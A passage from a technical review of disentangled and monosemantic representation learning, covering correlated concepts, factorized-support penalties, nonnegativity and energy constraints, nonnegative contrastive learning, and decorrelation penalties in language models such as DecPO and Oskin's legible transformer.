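Something similar happens to concepts that vary by degree, such as foot length and body height, an example from *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020). If both are Gaussian with variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, a unit for each gives a TC of 0.83 nats. If the two units encode the sum and difference instead, both covariance and TC fall to zero. One unit then measures overall size, and the other measures how long the feet are for the person's height. This 45-degree rotation left the penalty unchanged when the concepts were independent Gaussians, but here it removes the penalty, so training has a reason to mix the concepts.

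A VAE has this problem even without an extra penalty, because its prior has independent units. If each unit controls one concept, the decoder generates concepts independently and produces too many tall people with tiny feet. Träuble and colleagues prove that when continuous concepts are dependent and the prior is not, a model can match the distribution of the data only by mixing the concepts. Their proof also implies that if each image determines its concepts, the average log-likelihood of a model that keeps them separate falls short of the best possible by at least their TC, which is 0.83 nats per image in this example. Locatello and colleagues had shown that mixed and separated models can fit equally well when the concepts are independent, but the best mixed model fits better when they are dependent.

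Foot length and height may need separate units even if a network has only seen them vary together and overall size is arguably a reasonable concept for it to use. Träuble and colleagues argue that the relation between the two may differ in people of another age or sex. A user may also want to change one property without the other, or to make a decision that ignores one of them for fairness. For these purposes, the units should not depend on how often two properties coincided in the training data.

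### Training on correlated data

Chen and colleagues tried β-TCVAE on dependent concepts in their original paper. They took synthetic faces, fixed everything except two aspects of pose, and drew training images in four ways:

- both concepts uniform and independent;
- independent, but with some values more common than others;
- uncorrelated but dependent;
- correlated.

Under every sampling scheme, some runs separated the two concepts, although success was less likely overall when the sampling was uneven. β-TCVAE did better in all four cases than β-VAE and InfoGAN, another method for learning such units. The test was mild, however, because every combination of values occurred and the most common was at most four times as likely as the rarest.

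Träuble and colleagues used much stronger dependence. They chose two concepts in each data set, scaled their values to run from 0 to 1, and sampled images with probability proportional to

exp( −(c₁ − c₂)² / (2σ²) ),

so that a smaller σ ties the concepts more closely together. They used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, which correspond to correlations of about 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 if the concepts take many values. The most common combinations are then about 270,000, 23 and 2.8 times as likely as the rarest ones. The test by Chen and colleagues falls between the two weaker settings.

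For each data set and strength, they trained 180 models. They used the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues, with six penalty settings per method and five random seeds per setting. To measure mixing, they trained decision trees to predict the concepts from the units and recorded how much each prediction relied on each unit. They then deleted the links between units and concepts that were weaker than a threshold, which they gradually raised. The *entanglement score* of two concepts is the highest threshold at which shared units still connect them. The last column of the table gives the median score of the other pairs of concepts at σ = 0.2.

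| Data and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Robot arm, two directions of movement | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Stronger correlation led to more mixing on all three data sets, but the effect was large only on 3D Shapes. On the other two, the models separated concepts less well to begin with, so the correlation had less separation to reduce.

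Results for individual methods on 3D Shapes suggest that the TC penalty contributes to the mixing. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE had lower entanglement scores than β-VAE without correlation (0.03 and 0.05, against 0.08), but higher scores at σ = 0.2 (0.48 and 0.41, against 0.38). The best-separated model at that correlation strength still had two units that both encoded size and angle. One tracked size and angle rising together, and the other tracked one relative to the other, much like the units for overall size and relative foot length.

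The standard disentanglement metrics showed no clear trend as the correlation between two concepts grew, partly because the metrics average over all the concepts. When Träuble and colleagues computed them for just the correlated pair, only the DCI score clearly tracked how much the two were mixed.

### Repairing the units with a few labels

The mixed units had not lost the concepts. The same model could reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that had practically no chance of appearing in training. It placed their codes where one would expect from extending the pattern of the training codes. Träuble and colleagues therefore tried to correct the units after training:

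1. Collect a few images with labels for the two correlated concepts.
2. Use decision trees to find the two units that matter most for predicting them.
3. Fit a linear regression from these two units to the two concepts.
4. Replace the units with the regression's predictions.

On 3D Shapes at σ = 0.2, using 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 reduced it only to 0.15, still above the 0.07 for other pairs. At σ = 0.4, using 100 labelled images reduced the score from 0.26 to 0.10.

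The repair can fail if the mixture involves more than two units, or if a concept has no natural order, as with colour. Replacing the regression with a small neural network helped in the second case. With 1,000 labels, this lowered the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. Someone also has to know which concepts are correlated in order to label them.

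Träuble and colleagues got better results by training models on pairs of images that differ in a single concept. They didn't label which concept had changed, but the models often got perfect DCI scores even when concepts were strongly correlated. The method averages the two images' codes on the units that seem unchanged, which pushes each change into few units. The information that separates the concepts comes from how the images were paired, not from independence between concepts.

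### Independence of range

It may be a mistake to require that units be statistically independent. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) propose the weaker condition that every value of one unit can occur with every value of another, however rarely. For example, cows are mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, but a cow on sand is possible. The set of values that can occur is called the *support* of a distribution, and it is *factorized* if it contains every combination of the units' separate values. Independent units always have factorized support, but strongly correlated units can have it too.

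The penalty compares the combinations in a batch with those that could be made by recombining its values. For units i and j, take the value u of unit i from one input and the value v of unit j from another. Find the input whose actual pair of values is closest to (u, v), and record the distance. The penalty for the two units is the largest such distance over all recombinations:

max over u, v of [ min over n of the distance from (u, v) to (zᵢⁿ, zⱼⁿ) ].

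The penalty sums a *Hausdorff distance*, a standard measure of how far apart two sets are, over pairs of units. Roth and colleagues use pairs because no realistic data set contains every combination of many concepts.

For example, suppose two units' activations are (0, 0) on 49 inputs in a batch of 100, (1, 1) on another 49, (0, 1) on one and (1, 0) on one. The units have a correlation of 0.96, but the penalty is zero because every combination of their values occurs. Without the inputs that give (0, 1) and (1, 0), the penalty would be 1.

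The penalty can also detect rotation. If two concepts fill a square with sides of length 1, giving each its own unit makes the penalty zero. If the units are rotated by 45 degrees, their values fill a diamond, leaving the corners of the square around it empty, each 0.5 from the nearest possible code. These distances depend on which combinations of values occur, not how often, so they are the same for correlated concepts that fill the same square. The concepts must have a limited range, because Gaussian concepts can take any combination of values before or after rotation.

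Roth and colleagues combined the penalty with reconstruction error to prevent collapse. They tested it with one, two or three pairs of concepts correlated (σ = 0.1 in the table below) and with one concept correlated with all the others (σ = 0.2). The table gives median DCI Disentanglement scores, in percent, on uncorrelated test images from 3D Shapes.

| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One concept with all others |
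|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| FactorVAE | 66.1 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 31.6 |
| β-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| Range penalty, no KL term | 78.3 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with range penalty | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| β-TCVAE with range penalty | 85.7 | 75.2 | 68.3 | 51.6 | 61.5 |

Adding the range penalty to β-VAE raised its score by two thirds in the last column. The penalty also did well without the KL term, which suggests that pressure towards independent frequencies is not essential. It raised scores on uncorrelated data too, so its benefits do not come only from tolerating correlation. Correlation still lowered scores when the penalty was used. The score of β-VAE with the range penalty fell from 91.2 to 47.9 as three pairs of concepts became correlated. On dSprites, the same method scored 49.9 without correlation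 and between 14.6 and 38.2 with it, depending on which concepts were correlated and how strongly.

Before Roth and colleagues, Wang and Jordan derived the same condition from a causal definition of disentanglement in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021). Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) that training for independent support improved the recovery of correlated variables whose ranges were independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) also includes a condition on range in its theory of nonnegative networks.

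Factorized support cannot identify single-concept units on its own. It is a weaker condition than independence, so every independent mixture satisfies it, including the units a + 2b and c + 2d, and the three units for indoor scenes, dogs and cars. Roth and colleagues accept this and, like the TC methods, rely on the network's inductive biases to find single-concept units.

### Combinations that never occur

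The concepts "animal" and "dog" also violate the weaker condition, because every dog is an animal. The exact units for "animal" and "dog", in that order, take the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), but never (0, 1). The missing combination is at a distance of 1 from the nearest one that occurs, so the range penalty is 1. The penalty is also 1 for the units "animal other than a dog" and "dog", which are never both active. It therefore no longer favours this less natural pair, but treats the two pairs equally.

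The penalty discourages any code that uses two on-off units to distinguish no animal, a dog and another animal, because one of the units' four combinations is never used. The network can avoid the penalty by dropping "dog", or by using one unit with the values 0, 1 and 2 for no animal, another animal and a dog. With cats and horses added, that unit would need a separate value for each, which would make it polysemantic in the same way as a + 2b.

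Sparse concepts can produce a penalty even when every combination is possible. If two independent concepts are each present in 1% of inputs, and each has its own unit, there is an 83% chance that both appear in a batch of 256 but never in the same input. The measured penalty is then 1, although the units are independent and perfectly monosemantic. The benchmarks of Roth and colleagues don't test this case, because every concept in them has a value in every image.

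Ross and Doshi-Velez build a hierarchy of concepts into the penalty in *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (2021). One of their data sets has images of moons, stars and spaceships. Moons have a phase, stars have a shine and ships have an angle, and some ships also have a jet with a length. A unit for jet length should be inactive in images without a jet. They adapt FactorVAE's shuffling to move a unit's values only among the inputs where that unit is active.

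The same idea reverses the preference in the animal and dog example. Shuffling the dog unit only among inputs that contain an animal gives a penalty of zero, because the animal unit is always 1 there and the shuffle doesn't change how the two units combine. If the other unit instead responds only to animals other than dogs, exactly one of the two units is active for each animal. Shuffling both units among animals breaks this pattern and gives a penalty of about 0.05 bits.

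Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the two kinds of shuffling on artificial data made of line segments. They gave the network the true hierarchy and trained it to place each input in the correct branch. Adding the ordinary TC penalty did not appear to help, while the restricted penalty brought separation close to that of a network trained on the concepts' true values. The restricted penalty failed when they left out the training on branches.

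A designer who doesn't know the hierarchy must infer it. Ross and Doshi-Velez's algorithm for this recovered the hierarchy exactly on eight of nine small artificial data sets. It groups inputs by the directions in which their neighbours vary, so it depends on different branches having continuous properties of their own, such as the phase of a moon or the angle of a ship.

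## Nonnegativity and low activity as additional constraints

Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty requires a hierarchy of concepts, and Concept Whitening requires labelled examples. Two constraints borrowed from biology require neither. Neurons in the brain cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. If a network's units are also nonnegative and training penalizes their activity, a unit that mixes two concepts can incur a larger penalty than two units that each represent one concept.

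### The cost of a mixed unit

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved this for units that are weighted sums of independent concepts plus an offset. They measure energy as the average squared activation, summed over units. For a single unit, this is its variance plus its squared mean, so a unit with a large offset uses a lot of energy even if it varies little.

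Suppose that two independent concepts, a and b, are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Both have mean 0 and variance 1/3. If each has its own unit, the units need an offset of 1 to stay nonnegative:

z₁ = a + 1 and z₂ = b + 1.

Each unit has energy 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, which makes 8/3 in total. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees:

z₁ = (a + b)/√2 + √2 and z₂ = (a − b)/√2 + √2.

The variances are still 1/3. But a and b can both be −1, so their sum can be as low as −2, and the first unit needs an offset of 2/√2 = √2. The second unit needs the same offset because a can be −1 when b is 1. Each unit now has energy 1/3 + 2 = 7/3, and the total of 14/3 is 75% higher than before. For a rotation by any angle θ, the total is

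8/3 + 2|sin 2θ|.

This is lowest when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, where the rotation only swaps the units or flips their signs. A covariance penalty is the same at every angle.

The general proof works the same way. If every concept ranges from −r to r, a unit's offset is r times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Squaring that sum produces a product of two weights for every pair of concepts the unit mixes, and these products are the extra penalty for mixing. They vanish only if each unit has at most one nonzero weight. The proof assumes the concepts have equal variances and ranges, but the shape of their distributions doesn't matter.

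The two constraints only work together. Without nonnegativity, the offsets would be zero and the energy would be 2/3 at every angle. Nonnegativity makes offsets necessary, but only the activity penalty keeps them small. Training also needs a penalty on weights, because the network could otherwise shrink its activations and enlarge the next layer's weights, as it can to avoid the DeCov penalty. In a second theorem, Whittington and colleagues therefore fix the total size of the readout weights, which reconstruct the data from the units. Even though the network receives only a linear mixture of the concepts, the linear code with the least energy gives every concept its own unit or units.

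That theorem assumes that the concepts' directions in the data are perpendicular and equally long. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theory to overlapping directions. The weight penalty then favors overlap between the concepts in the hidden layer too. This can make a network mix concepts it would otherwise separate, or occasionally separate concepts it would otherwise mix.

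Unlike the DeCov penalty, the extra energy from mixing does not shrink as concepts become rarer. If a and b are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, separate units have energy 2p. The rotated units have energy 2p + ½, because a − b can be negative and so needs a constant offset to stay nonnegative. At p = 0.01, the energies are 0.02 for separate units and 0.52 for rotated units.

### Codes that avoid the offset

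A ReLU network can also keep its units nonnegative without an offset by putting the positive part of a quantity in one unit and the negative part in another. Whittington and colleagues overlooked such codes in the published version of their second theorem, and a later correction restricts the theorem to linear codes.

The correction includes a counterexample. Let u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2, with a and b again between −1 and 1, and use four units:

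ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v).

The next layer can recover u and v by subtraction, and then a and b. Every unit responds to both concepts, yet the total energy is only 2/3. The best linear code with readout weights of the same total size has energy 4/3. (This is the code a + 1 and b + 1 with its activations divided by √2, since the larger weights allow smaller activations.)

Splitting a and b themselves into positive and negative parts also gives an energy of 2/3, as does splitting any other rotation of them. Minimising energy therefore no longer favours single-concept units, and the solution can again be rotated without changing the energy.

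This problem affects concepts that are either present or absent less, because they have no negative part to split off. Separate units for two such concepts need squared readout weights that sum to 2. The rotated code needs a third unit for the negative part of a − b, which raises the sum to 3 without reducing activity. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington likewise find that splitting a variable into two opposite units is efficient when the variable is dense but not when it is sparse. They use this to explain why the retina has such pairs of neurons.

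### Training with the constraints

For nonlinear networks, the evidence is experimental. Whittington and colleagues measured how much of each unit's information about concepts concerns the single concept it encodes most strongly. They averaged this share over active units and rescaled it so that information spread evenly across concepts scores zero. Unlike MIG, this score allows several units to encode the same concept but penalises a unit for encoding several concepts, so the unit 10a + b would score zero.

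The first experiment used a linear network with 188 hidden units, trained on data that mixed six independent concepts. The hidden units separated the concepts when training combined nonnegativity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty, but mixed them when any one of these was missing. Networks with five hidden ReLU layers separated the concepts in every layer. When the inputs were cubed, so that the network had to undo a nonlinear mixture, only the later layers separated them. Autoencoders with these constraints also recovered the six concepts from both linear and nonlinear mixtures.

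A penalty on the sum of absolute activations, the usual way to encourage sparsity, did not separate concepts that vary all the time. The example with a and b between −1 and 1 suggests why. Without offsets, the average absolute activations add up to 1 for separate units and 0.94 for rotated units, so the penalty is lower for the rotated units, which mix the concepts. For two concepts that are each present 10% of the time, the totals are 0.20 and 0.27, so the penalty is lower for separate units. Consistent with this, the penalty did work in an experiment with six categories, only one of which was present at a time. Sparse autoencoders, which rely on sparsity to find single-concept units, therefore depend on the concepts being sparse.

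Whittington and colleagues compared their approach with total-correlation methods only indirectly. On 3D Shapes, they trained variational autoencoders with nonnegative means and a penalty on the decoder's weights. They added no penalty on activity because the KL term already penalizes the squared means. At good reconstruction quality, these models generally had higher MIG than the β-VAEs they trained themselves, and adding a ReLU to a β-VAE raised its MIG. They did not train FactorVAE or β-TCVAE, but they describe their scores as competitive with, and often better than, those Locatello and colleagues published for such models. Differences in training could explain some of that advantage.

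### Range instead of independence

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the best nonnegative linear autoencoder separates concepts. The condition also covers dependent concepts, which are harder to handle than independent ones.

Let a and b have mean 0 and lowest values −m and −n, with signs chosen so that neither concept's lowest value is further from zero than its highest. Consider a unit that computes va + wb plus the smallest offset that keeps it nonnegative. Replacing it with two units, one for each concept, saves energy if

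(offset)² + 2vw Cov(a, b) > v²m² + w²n².

The left side is the penalty for the mixed unit and the right side is the penalty for the two separate units, after cancelling the variances that appear in both. The optimal network has only single-concept units exactly when this condition holds for every mixture. With more concepts, the sums run over all of them. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't affect whether the network mixes concepts.

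The most important factor is whether the concepts reach their extremes together. If they do, the mixed unit needs a large offset. The table gives the energy of separate units and of units rotated by 45 degrees, with signs chosen to keep the offsets small.

| Two concepts | Correlation | Separate units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
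| On-off, with all four combinations but two of them rare | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| cos t and cos 2t | 0 | 3.00 | 2.27 |

The second row shows the earlier batch of 100 inputs, in which the concepts agree 98 times. An independence penalty would discourage separate units here, but minimizing energy favours them. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues prove that concepts always separate if every pair of extreme values can occur together, however strongly the concepts are correlated. This condition is weaker than factorized support because it doesn't require every combination of intermediate values to be possible.

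In the third row, the concepts are uncorrelated but should mix. When cos t is at either extreme, cos 2t is at its maximum, so the two never reach their minimums together. Their sum never falls below −1.125, whereas it would reach −2 if they were independent. A mixed unit can therefore have a much smaller offset.

Geometrically, the condition requires that, for two uncorrelated concepts that range from −1 to 1, the smallest convex shape around the data enclose a circle of radius 1. Data that fill the whole square meet this condition. Cutting equal corners off the square makes the network mix the concepts only once the cuts go past a regular octagon, which has 17% less area than the square. A positive correlation stretches the circle into an ellipse that points towards the corners where one concept is high and the other low, and the correlation also makes data in those corners rare.

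"Animal" and "dog" fail the condition because a dog never appears without an animal. Suppose again that 10% of inputs contain an animal and 2% a dog. If the animal unit's response to dogs weakens by a small fraction ε, the energy falls by about 0.04ε. The weight penalty rises only in proportion to ε², so a small enough change always lowers the total penalty. Like the independence penalties, the energy penalty therefore pushes the network towards an unwanted unit for animals other than dogs. By contrast, Whittington and colleagues prove that mutually exclusive categories each get their own units if they are equally common.

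### Evidence from networks and brains

Across many artificial data sets, the condition correctly predicted which linear autoencoders would separate the concepts, while the total correlation of the concepts did not. Removing a single critical data point turned a separated code into a mixed one.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues then trained nonlinear networks to report a lit pixel's location in an image as a region and a position within that region. When region and position were independent, the hidden ReLU units separated them, but only if training also penalised activity and weights. Removing corner combinations from the data caused far more mixing than introducing correlations that left every combination possible, even when both changes created the same amount of dependence. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not cause mixing. The results were similar for an autoencoder trained directly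 on the concepts and for one that restricts each latent variable to a few values and was trained on realistic images of a robot arm.

The theory also offers an explanation for two recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a brain region where *grid cells* represent an animal's position. In experiments by Butler and colleagues, rewards rotated the grid patterns, but the cells still represented only position. In those by Boccara and colleagues, the patterns warped towards the rewards, so the cells mixed position and reward. Reward and position were dependent in both cases, but Butler and colleagues sometimes scattered rewards at random, so every combination of the two could occur, while Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward sites fixed during a day. Recurrent networks trained on simulated versions of the tasks represented position and reward in separate units until every room had fixed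 rewards, and then mixed them. The explanation fits both results, but it came after the recordings, and other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated and represented each object with its own units. When the researchers analysed only two of the objects, the units for the third seemed to respond to both. A test for mixing can therefore make units look polysemantic if it leaves out the concept they represent.

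The theory assumes perfect reconstruction, which gives a very rare combination as much influence as a common one. Real networks can reconstruct the rare combination imperfectly. In a test with two on-off concepts, one of the four combinations had a probability of 0.01. The network separated the concepts when errors were penalized heavily, but mixed them when the penalty was smaller. Even if every combination is possible, the network may not separate the concepts if it rarely encounters some of the combinations.

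### Nonnegative contrastive learning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested nonnegativity in larger image networks in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*. *Contrastive learning* is self-supervised training that makes the representations of two distorted versions of the same image similar and those of different images dissimilar. The usual losses measure similarity by the dot product of two representations, f(x) · f(x′), which doesn't change when the same rotation is applied to both, so every rotation of a good solution is equally good.

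One way to impose nonnegativity is to pass the network's outputs through a ReLU before computing the loss. Suppose the representations of two images are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any rotation that does more than swap the units would make one of these numbers negative, which the ReLU does not allow.

The theorem in the paper generalises this example. It assumes that the images belong to hidden classes, that the two versions in a pair come independently from the same class, and that there are as many units as classes. If every class has at least one image that belongs to it alone, the best solution is unique apart from the order of the units. Each unit then corresponds to one class, and its activation is proportional to the probability that the image belongs to that class. The proof uses these single-class images to show that every entry of the rotation matrix must be nonnegative, and a rotation matrix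 without negative entries can only reorder the units.

Wang and colleagues measured each unit's consistency as the share of the images activating it that belong to their most common class. Nonnegative training raised this share on their benchmarks. The images that most strongly activated an ordinary unit often came from quite different classes, such as deer and airplanes, while those for a nonnegative unit mostly came from one. Sparsity may explain part of the gain in consistency, since about 90% of the nonnegative units were zero on a given image, whereas the ordinary units were almost never exactly zero.

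They also estimated how much information each unit carries about the image beyond what the other units carry. On 100 ImageNet classes, nonnegative training raised the average for the top 100 units from 0.69 to 3.87 hundredths, but the average for all units rose only from 0.47 to 0.48 hundredths. On dSprites, MIG rose from 0.037 to 0.065, still below the 0.16 to 0.18 that Simon and colleagues found for FactorVAE and β-TCVAE.

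Training a linear classifier on only 512 of the 2,048 units gives clearer evidence that the axes had become special. In the ordinary network, choosing those units at random reduced accuracy only from 66.8% to 66.2%, as one would expect if the information were spread over all the units. In the nonnegative network, choosing them at random reduced accuracy from 68.9% to 64.3%, while keeping the units with the highest average activation did not reduce it.

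These units are outputs of the projector, which researchers usually discard after training. The theorem links them to classes of images, not to properties that several classes share. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) identifies such shared properties as a source of conflict during training, adds a mechanism that suppresses them, and reports a 142.1% gain in semantic consistency over earlier methods.

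### More concepts than units

All of these theorems assume that the network has enough units. The range condition requires more units than concepts, and the uniqueness theorem for contrastive learning requires one unit per class. Whittington and colleagues gave their networks 188 hidden units for six concepts. The constraints can align concept directions with neurons, but they cannot by themselves undo superposition. The five ReLU neurons in Elhage and colleagues' toy model were also nonnegative, but they became polysemantic when the ten concepts were sparse.

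An activity penalty can change which concepts such a network keeps. Take the unit a + 2b, where each concept is present with probability 0.01. Its energy is 0.0504, compared with 0.01 for a unit that represents only a. Dropping b adds 0.0099 to the reconstruction error. Ignoring any weight penalty, the network should pool the two concepts if the activity penalty per unit of energy is below about 0.25. Above that, it should drop b, which would make the unit monosemantic but remove a concept from the network.

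## Tests in language models and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can compare each unit in a toy model with a known list of concepts, but nobody has such a list for a language model, which probably has far more concepts than neurons. Some researchers have added a decorrelation penalty while training the language model itself, hoping that each neuron would respond to fewer concepts. Others leave the model unchanged and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to represent its activations using a larger set of units, sometimes with a decorrelation penalty on those units. The penalties differ considerably in what they decorrelate, and few experiments check how many concepts a unit responds to.

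### Decorrelation in preference training

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan and colleagues add a decorrelation term to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. For a prompt x with preferred response y and rejected response y′, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] − β log[ π(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x) ] ),

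where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the original model, by more than that of the rejected one. With few training pairs, the model can keep lowering the loss by widening this gap without limit, so it easily overfits.

Their method, DecPO, adds the term

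0.0001 × ‖zzᵀ − I‖²,

where z holds normalized activations from a feed-forward layer and the double bars mean the sum of squared entries. They apply the term to one block of the network at a time. The best block varied with the task. A middle block worked best for avoiding toxic language, and a very early one for finding positive thoughts about a bad situation.

For the toxicity test, the models continued a toxic sentence, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each continuation was valid and non-toxic. The table gives the percentage that passed. The L1 column is for DPO with a penalty on the sum of absolute activations.

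| Model | DPO | DPO with L1 | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 30 | 28 | 43 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56 | 58 | 57 |

On the toxicity task, DecPO improved on DPO by 12 or 13 points for the two Llama-2 models but by only one point for Llama-3, where the L1 penalty did slightly better. These scores partly reflect willingness to answer, since a refusal counts as a failure and the chat models often apologized instead of continuing the sentence. On the other two tasks, positive thoughts and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), DecPO had the highest score for all three models.

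These scores measure behaviour, and a model can become less toxic without any of its neurons becoming purer. Yan and colleagues attribute the results to the penalty reducing overfitting, as DeCov did in image classifiers. Their measure of decorrelation rose quickly during DPO and then fell. They interpret the fall as overfitting, and DecPO slowed it.

### Comparing inputs instead of neurons

The claim that DecPO makes neurons more monosemantic depends on that measure of decorrelation. For the Llama models, it is one minus the cosine similarity between the activations for two different inputs:

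1 − (z · z′) / (|z| |z′|).

This measure compares two texts across all the neurons, whereas DeCov compares two neurons across many inputs. It cannot detect whether concepts line up with neurons. Suppose one text contains only concept a and another contains only concept b. If each concept has its own neuron, the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. If the neurons are a + b and a − b, the activations are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the similarity is still 0, although both neurons respond to both concepts. Rotating the neurons never changes the measure, because rotation preserves every dot product between inputs.

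The measure can even count against single-concept neurons. Suppose a network has one neuron each for dogs, drivers and anger, and it reads one text about an angry dog and another about an angry driver. The activations are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and their similarity is 0.5 because the anger neuron correctly responds to both texts. To bring the similarity to zero, the network would have to represent anger differently in the two texts or stop representing it in one of them.

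The toy model's sum of squared overlaps between concept directions, from which Yan and colleagues derive their measure, has the same limitation. If W is the matrix of concept directions and Q rotates the neurons, then

(QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW,

so all the overlaps stay the same. A sum of zero means that the concepts have perpendicular directions, but the directions can lie at any angle to the neurons.

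The step from weights to activations also has a gap. Yan and colleagues write the activations as Z = WX, assume that XᵀX = I and that WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D, and conclude that ZᵀZ = XᵀDX is also diagonal. This holds if the diagonal entries of D are all equal, but not in general. For example, if the entries are 2 and 1 and X is a rotation by 45 degrees, XᵀDX has off-diagonal entries of size 0.5.

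The paper doesn't specify whether each row of z is an input or a neuron, so it is unclear whether the matrix zzᵀ in the penalty compares inputs or neurons. If it compares neurons, DecPO would be similar to DeCov, which doesn't penalize many mixtures of concepts.

Yan and colleagues also report that DecPO makes activations sparser, but they measure sparsity by the variance across the neurons for a given input. The activations (2, 0, 0, 0) have a variance of 0.75, while (1, −1, 1, −1) gets a higher score of 1, even though it has the same length and every neuron is active. They also list the words that the most prominent neurons promote. In the last layer of a model trained on the toxicity data, these include "killed", "destroyed" and "injured". They give no such list for ordinary DPO or the original model, so this doesn't show that DecPO made the neurons' themes so coherent.

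The GPT-2 experiments used a different measure, based on each neuron's bias and incoming weights. By this measure, DPO made the earlier layers more monosemantic and the later ones less so. The measure's formula describes mutually exclusive on-off concepts in two dimensions, so the results are at best indirect evidence about neurons in a real model.

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *SAFR*, also penalize overlap between the vectors of different tokens. They call a token "polysemantic" if its vector overlaps with those of other tokens, which is different from a neuron responding to several concepts. Their method discourages overlap for important words and encourages it between words that the network's attention links. They measured each token's capacity as Scherlis and colleagues do for concepts, then deleted the 30% of tokens with the largest capacity. In a one-layer transformer trained with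 their method to classify film reviews, this lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 55.8%, compared with a fall from 70.2% to 66.2% in an ordinary network. The method therefore seems to give more capacity to the words that the classifier needs. The test doesn't examine single neurons, and rotating the neurons would leave every capacity unchanged.

### A transformer with decorrelated neurons

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, does penalize correlations between neurons. The model is a small transformer with 125 million parameters and an unusual feed-forward layer. Each unit there has two inputs, A and B, that lie between 0 and 1, and computes either AB ("A and B") or A(1 − B) ("A and not B"). To make A and B act like yes-or-no detectors, training penalizes the average of v(1 − v), where v is the value of one of them. This average equals

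μ(1 − μ) − Var(v),

where μ is the mean of v. It is zero for a detector that is always 0 or 1, but also for one that is permanently stuck at 1. With this penalty alone, most of the feed-forward detectors got stuck. Oskin therefore added a penalty for low variance, similar to the one in VICReg, and let each unit blend its logical operation with an ordinary activation function.

Oskin counts a detector as *selective* if more than half of its values are within 0.1 of either 0 or 1 and its variance is at least 0.003. In the improved model, 78% of the detectors in the feed-forward layers were selective. Oskin then added the average squared correlation between detectors to the loss and tried six weights for this penalty. In the table, the third column shows how many later units read a given concept, and the fourth shows how many components it takes to reconstruct a unit's input.

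| Penalty weight | Average correlation | Readers per concept | Components per unit | Selective (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 78.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.003 | 0.09 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 70.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 63.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 51.6 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 14.9 | 62.2 |

The penalty almost eliminated the correlations without making the model worse at predicting text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, accuracy was 23.2% without the penalty and 23.9% at its strongest setting. But the share of selective detectors fell. Oskin concludes that decorrelation changes how units connect to one another but does not make each unit easier to interpret.

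A detector that switches on for both cats and cars would qualify as "selective", because the definition does not require a single concept. The definition also excludes detectors for rare concepts. A perfect on-off detector for a concept with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is below 0.003 when the concept appears in fewer than about three in a thousand tokens. Such a detector would be counted as stuck, and the variance penalty would push it to be active more often. Many detectors also have a variance just above the threshold, so small changes during training can move the count by tens of percentage points.

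Oskin found a clearer benefit in editing. Without the penalty, changing a concept required editing a group of units with a median size of 562. At the strongest penalty, editing one unit was enough, and the side effects were roughly a hundred times smaller. Oskin measured side effects as the change in the model's predictions at positions where the edited unit was inactive. If a unit responded to two unrelated concepts, an edit meant for one would also affect the other, but this measure would not count that damage because the unit is active for both.

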